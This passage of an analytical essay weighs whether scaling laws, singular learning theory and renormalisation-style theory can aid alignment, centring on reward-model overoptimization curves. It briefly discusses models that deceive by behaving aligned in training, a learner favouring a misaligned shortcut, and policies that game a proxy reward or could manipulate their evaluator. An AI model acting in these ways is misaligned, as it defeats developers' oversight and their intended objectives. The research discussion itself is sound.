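Engineers estimate the constants S₀ and m by breaking many samples. With m = 10, about 63% of pieces break at S₀, but only one in a thousand breaks at half that stress. An engineer can therefore choose a safe load without knowing where the flaws are in any one piece. A developer could in principle do the same for reward models by training many proxies, recording the distance at which gold reward peaks for each, and stopping well short of most of those distances. Five proxies are too few to estimate such a distribution, and it would cover only reward models made in the same way. It also would not satisfy Chan's auditor, who wants to know about the one model up for approval.

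### Steam engines and the gas laws

Jesse Hoogland is more hopeful about theory, and thinks safety will depend on it. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compares the present to the early nineteenth century, when engineers improved steam engines by tinkering. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended making boilers from wrought iron instead of cast iron, fitting them with safety valves and testing them under pressure. Hoogland likens these measures to more interpretable designs, guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities in AI.

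A deeper understanding came later, with thermodynamics and then the kinetic theory of gases, which explained the empirical gas laws by the motion of molecules. Hoogland calls today's scaling laws "proto-theoretical" in the same sense. Developers can predict that more data, computation and parameters will improve overall performance, but predicting any particular capability is much harder. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the same history against people who believe trial and error will be enough for alignment, arguing that engineers kept raising pressures and temperatures until safety required theory.

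The history of steam boilers supports both sides. A safety valve opens at a set pressure, and an engineer can install one without a theory of molecules. But the gas laws do not determine how much pressure a given boiler can take, which depends on its metal and rivets, so engineers test the boiler to find out. A limit on KL divergence works like the valve. The developer can estimate the divergence during training, but the safe limit depends on the proxy, and the developer must measure gold reward to find it. The formulas help interpret those measurements but cannot replace them.

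Hoogland does not think that loss, the quantity in the usual scaling laws, contains enough information to judge whether a model is safe. Two models can reach the same loss with different algorithms, and they can behave identically on the training data but differently in deployment, as a deceptive model and an aligned one would. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data do not determine a unique solution. They conclude that standard tests cannot provide assurance of safety and that researchers need to study the model's internal structure.

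Yet their main theoretical tool is itself coarse-grained. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes an idealized Bayesian learner. After n training examples, this learner compares regions of weight space by a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

n × (loss) + λ log n,

and favours the region where it is lowest. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a broad basin, which represents a simpler solution, has a small λ.

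The formula implies that the learner can select a simple solution over a more accurate one. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned shortcut is simpler than the intended solution, with a learning coefficient lower by 100, but has a loss higher by 0.001. The learner then selects the shortcut as long as n/log n is below 100/0.001 = 100,000, which holds up to about 1.4 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training data can specify the right behaviour perfectly and still produce the wrong model.

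Real training is not Bayesian inference, but it behaved similarly in one cited experiment. Small transformers learning to solve regression problems first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. However, the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized its training tasks. So λ can distinguish two solutions with equal loss, which a loss curve cannot do, but it does not indicate which one people want.

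### What averaging discards

Physicists use a systematic method called renormalisation to decide which details they can ignore. They average over small groups of components, rescale the result and repeat, watching which features grow and which fade. A simple case uses independent random numbers drawn from a lopsided distribution. Adding them in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 leaves the variance the same but shrinks the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by a factor of √2. After ten rounds about 3% of the skewness remains, so a physicist who cares about large groups can keep the variance and drop the skewness.

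Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to build tools of this kind for neural networks. They want to find the scales at which a network organizes information, and to get guarantees, or at least warnings, about when an interpretation can safely leave out fine detail. They do not claim that networks meet the physicists' strict conditions. If the project worked, it would answer one complaint about coarse-grained theories, that nobody knows what the averaging has hidden.

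Greenspan and colleagues leave open which measurements correspond to quantities that matter for safety. In physics, a detail is irrelevant if it stops affecting the large-scale description, and rare disasters can be irrelevant in this sense. For example, ten rounds of pairing combine 1,024 prompts, and if a policy fails catastrophically on a few of them, the result reflects those failures only through their contribution to the mean and variance. A bound on the discarded detail would therefore make people safer only if the preserved quantity already measured harm.

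A related argument is that many results on very wide networks hold for almost any training data, so they cannot explain behaviour that appears only when the data are meaningful. Defenders of the physics approach can reply that mean-field theories, which describe the whole population of neurons instead of each one, take the data distribution as an input. Critics answer that these theories use only coarse features of the distribution, such as moments like the mean and variance, which cannot distinguish intelligent text from garbage. The defenders' best response is that if somebody developed an understanding of the data, the theory could be used to apply it to networks.

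In the discussion of the *Quick Paper Review*, the commenter who compared gases with fracture argues that the failure of sophisticated theory to explain much about frontier models is evidence that the important complexity lies in the data. Chan disagrees. A well-known 2016 result showed that networks can fit random labels, from which nothing generalizes, so researchers have long known that a theory of generalization must account for the data. Data also can't be the whole explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset.

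The prompts, labels and responses enter the overoptimization formulas only through the coefficients α and β. A theory that used only coarse moments of the data could explain why gold reward rises at first, but predicting the later fall would also require information about the highest-scoring responses, which ordinary samples seldom include.

### Four claims that people run together

"Coarse-grained theory has nothing to offer alignment" can mean at least four things:

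- No aggregate that matters for alignment follows a simple law.
- Some do, but the laws are fitted to measurements and do not follow from a theory of how networks learn.
- The laws exist, but nobody can use them where the true objective cannot be measured.
- The laws may be useful, but they do not reveal a system's goals.

A single example would refute the claim that there are no coarse-grained laws about alignment, provided it was regular enough to predict new measurements and concerned something that people working on alignment care about. None of the writers discussed here defends that claim outright. Simon and colleagues come closest when they warn that most aggregate statistics follow no simple law, which leaves room for exceptions.

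Chan's complaint that theorists mostly explain what is already known falls under the claim about derivation, which concerns where the laws come from. To refute the complaint for overoptimization, someone would have to calculate β, or at least its trend with proxy size, from how reward models are trained, before measuring it. Fitting another curve to the data would not refute it, however good the fit.

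Usability is a practical matter, so a law could be usable where the objective cannot be measured even if nobody has derived it. To show that it is usable, a developer would have to predict the peak for a task with no gold scores, commit to that prediction, and have it confirmed later by a more reliable method.

Of these claims, Chan's remarks on auditing and Hoogland's example of the deceptive model come closest to supporting the one about goals. Simon and colleagues place goals at the level furthest from their own theory. To refute the claim about goals, someone would need an aggregate that differs between two systems with the same behaviour but different aims, and that indicates which system has which aim.

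People easily confuse these claims because they support similar conclusions. If no lawful aggregates existed, there would be nothing to derive, use or read goals from. But someone can hold that aggregates never reveal goals and still accept that they obey laws worth knowing. A critic who establishes the claim about goals has therefore not shown that aggregates are useless. A defender can't refute that claim by producing the overoptimization curve, because the curve doesn't show that aggregates reveal goals.

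The most natural use of the curve is to rebut the claim that no relevant laws exist. Even this use faces three objections, which imply either that the rebuttal fails or that it would matter little if it succeeded.

### "A fitted curve is not a theory"

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by testing several against the data, and no one has derived the coefficient β from how reward models learn. A critic can argue that a formula with two adjustable parameters will fit many smooth curves that rise and then fall, and that a good fit doesn't explain the curve.

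The usual reply is the precedent that Simon and colleagues invoke, that Kepler's and Boyle's laws also came before their explanations. Kepler published his third law in 1619. It states that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from the Sun. Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, gave the reason:

T² = (4π²/GM) a³

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Sun. For almost seventy years astronomers had a correct law without a theory behind it.

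That is a good answer to the claim that a fitted law cannot be real knowledge, but it relies on favourable examples. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k, in units of the Earth's distance, with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. This rule, the Titius-Bode law, also passed tests on new data. It gave 19.6 for Uranus, discovered in 1781 at 19.2, and 2.8 for the gap where astronomers found the asteroid Ceres in 1801. But it gave 38.8 for Neptune, discovered in 1846 at 30.1. Most astronomers now regard the rule as a coincidence or a loose tendency.

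The best-of-n formula has passed one such test, the extension from 1,000 samples to 60,000, so its record alone does not show which kind of law it is. Kepler's law had further support because its form also held for the moons of Jupiter, with only the constant changed. In Newton's formula, that constant depends only on the mass of the central body. It is about 1,047 times larger for Jupiter's moons than for the planets because the Sun is about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter.

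The overoptimization results partly meet this standard. The rise and fall also appears with other models and methods, and some of the differences between proxies correspond to orderly changes in α and β. It is less clear that the exact form carries over. Best-of-n and PPO needed different formulas from the start, and both formulas fitted direct alignment equally well.

An explanation would also show where the law stops working. Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, fails at very high pressures. Kinetic theory explains that this happens because molecules take up space and attract one another. Without such an explanation, engineers learn a law's limits by exceeding them. This part of the objection matters most for safety. A developer can use an unexplained law in familiar conditions, just as engineers used safety valves, but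 people worry about AI systems mainly because of conditions nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues expect that their laws may fail for policies able to manipulate the evaluator.

### "Gold reward measures performance, not safety"

According to this objection, the curve describes a model getting better and then worse at writing answers. On this view, a poor summary is a disappointing product, so a law about when summaries get worse concerns product quality rather than alignment, as a law about spelling mistakes would.

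The reply is that the curve shows a misspecified objective rather than a loss of ability. The proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, so the policy is still improving at what its developers trained it to do. The gap between the two scores therefore measures the difference between the objective the developers specified and the one they intended, to the extent that the gold model captures what they intended.

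A simplified calculation makes the difference between misspecification and performance plain. Suppose that under best-of-n the proxy reward rises along the straight line αd, which is the initial slope of the gold reward. The gap between them is then

αd − d(α − βd) = βd²,

and because d² is the KL divergence, every additional nat widens the gap by β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations after one nat. It reaches 1.25 at the peak, where the gold reward has also risen by 1.25, and 5 at 25 nats, where the gold reward is back where it started. Misspecification thus grows from the beginning, including the whole stretch over which the answers are getting better. (Real proxy scores bend slightly, and their scale depends on how researchers adjust them, so β is a gap per nat only in this idealized case.)

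Performance and safety are also harder to separate than the objection implies. OpenAI treated the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, a failure of answer quality, as a possible safety concern. The method also allows a gold standard that measures harm instead of helpfulness, though the formulas would have to be tested on it.

But this reply addresses only part of alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as ensuring that a system is trying to do what a person wants it to do. The gap between proxy and gold concerns what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the system is trying to do. In the example from singular learning theory, the training data specified the intended behaviour perfectly, yet learning still favoured a misaligned shortcut. A reward model could likewise match the gold standard, leaving no gap, while the policy learned something else that earned the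 same reward. The objection therefore fails for misspecified rewards, which are a recognized part of the alignment problem, but it holds against any claim that the curve covers the whole problem.

### "The coefficients require a gold standard"

On this view, the law works only where developers need it least. Fitting α and β requires a reliable gold standard, and a developer who has one could track its score and stop optimizing when the score begins to fall. The law would be most valuable where there is no such standard, as when a model writes arguments or plans that people cannot check, but nobody can fit α and β there.

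Part of the answer is that a law reduces the number of measurements needed even when a gold standard exists. If human ratings are expensive, a developer can collect a few early in training and use the formula to estimate the rest. But this helps only with cost, and the objection concerns cases where ratings are unreliable no matter how much the developer spends.

A better answer is that β may change predictably with the size of the proxy and its training data. If so, a developer could measure it in small experiments that have a gold standard and extrapolate to a large system that does not. The most successful practical result in learning mechanics works similarly. With ordinary settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Simon and colleagues describe the maximal update parameterization, which scales learning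 rates and initial weights by particular powers of the width. This keeps the best learning rate nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

The theory behind that scheme describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths, but researchers did learn from it which powers to use. Nobody has a comparable method for overoptimization that would keep the safe distance the same as reward models grow. Developers would have to extrapolate β along a fitted trend instead.

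The damage from a wrong extrapolation depends heavily on the optimization method. Suppose a developer predicts β = 0.35 and stops at the peak this value implies. The table shows how much of the maximum gain remains if the true β is higher. The figures for reinforcement learning assume α = 1, while those for best-of-n hold for any α that the developer knows.

| True β, when the prediction was 0.35 | Share of the maximum gain, best-of-n | Share of the maximum gain, reinforcement learning |
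|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 34% |
| 0.60 | 49% | −63% |

Small errors in β hardly matter, but under reinforcement learning the policy would lose two-thirds of the available gain if the true β were 0.5, and would end up worse than it started if it were 0.6. A developer who extrapolates would therefore need to know β to within perhaps 15%, or stop much earlier than the point the formula gives.

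The published trends do not yet give precise predictions outside the setting that produced them. In the original experiments, the coefficient β changed smoothly with proxy size but not with the amount of training data, and a proxy's random seed can also matter. A developer could reasonably extrapolate from a 1-billion-parameter proxy to a 3-billion-parameter one trained on the same comparisons, but extrapolating to a new dataset, a new kind of reward model or a much more capable policy would be a guess.

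Transferring the coefficients between tasks is harder than transferring them between model sizes. A developer might fit α and β on programming problems with thorough tests, then apply them to tasks that nobody can check. This assumes that the proxy fails in the same way on both. It probably doesn't, because the people who label the training comparisons make different mistakes when they cannot verify an answer. They are more likely to reward confidence, fluency and detail, and the reward model learns to do the same. The coefficients from the checkable tasks would then be too optimistic, and the developer could not detect this without gold scores.

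Researchers could test this assumption by temporarily withholding a gold standard they already have. They could take tasks with known answers, have labelers judge responses without enough time or expertise to check them, and train a proxy on those judgments. They would then predict the peak from experiments on easier tasks before looking at the true scores. The study by Wen and colleagues included most of these steps, but it did not trace the curve between its two measurements. If such predictions succeeded across several gaps in difficulty, a developer would have some basis for trusting them on tasks slightly harder than any that people can check.
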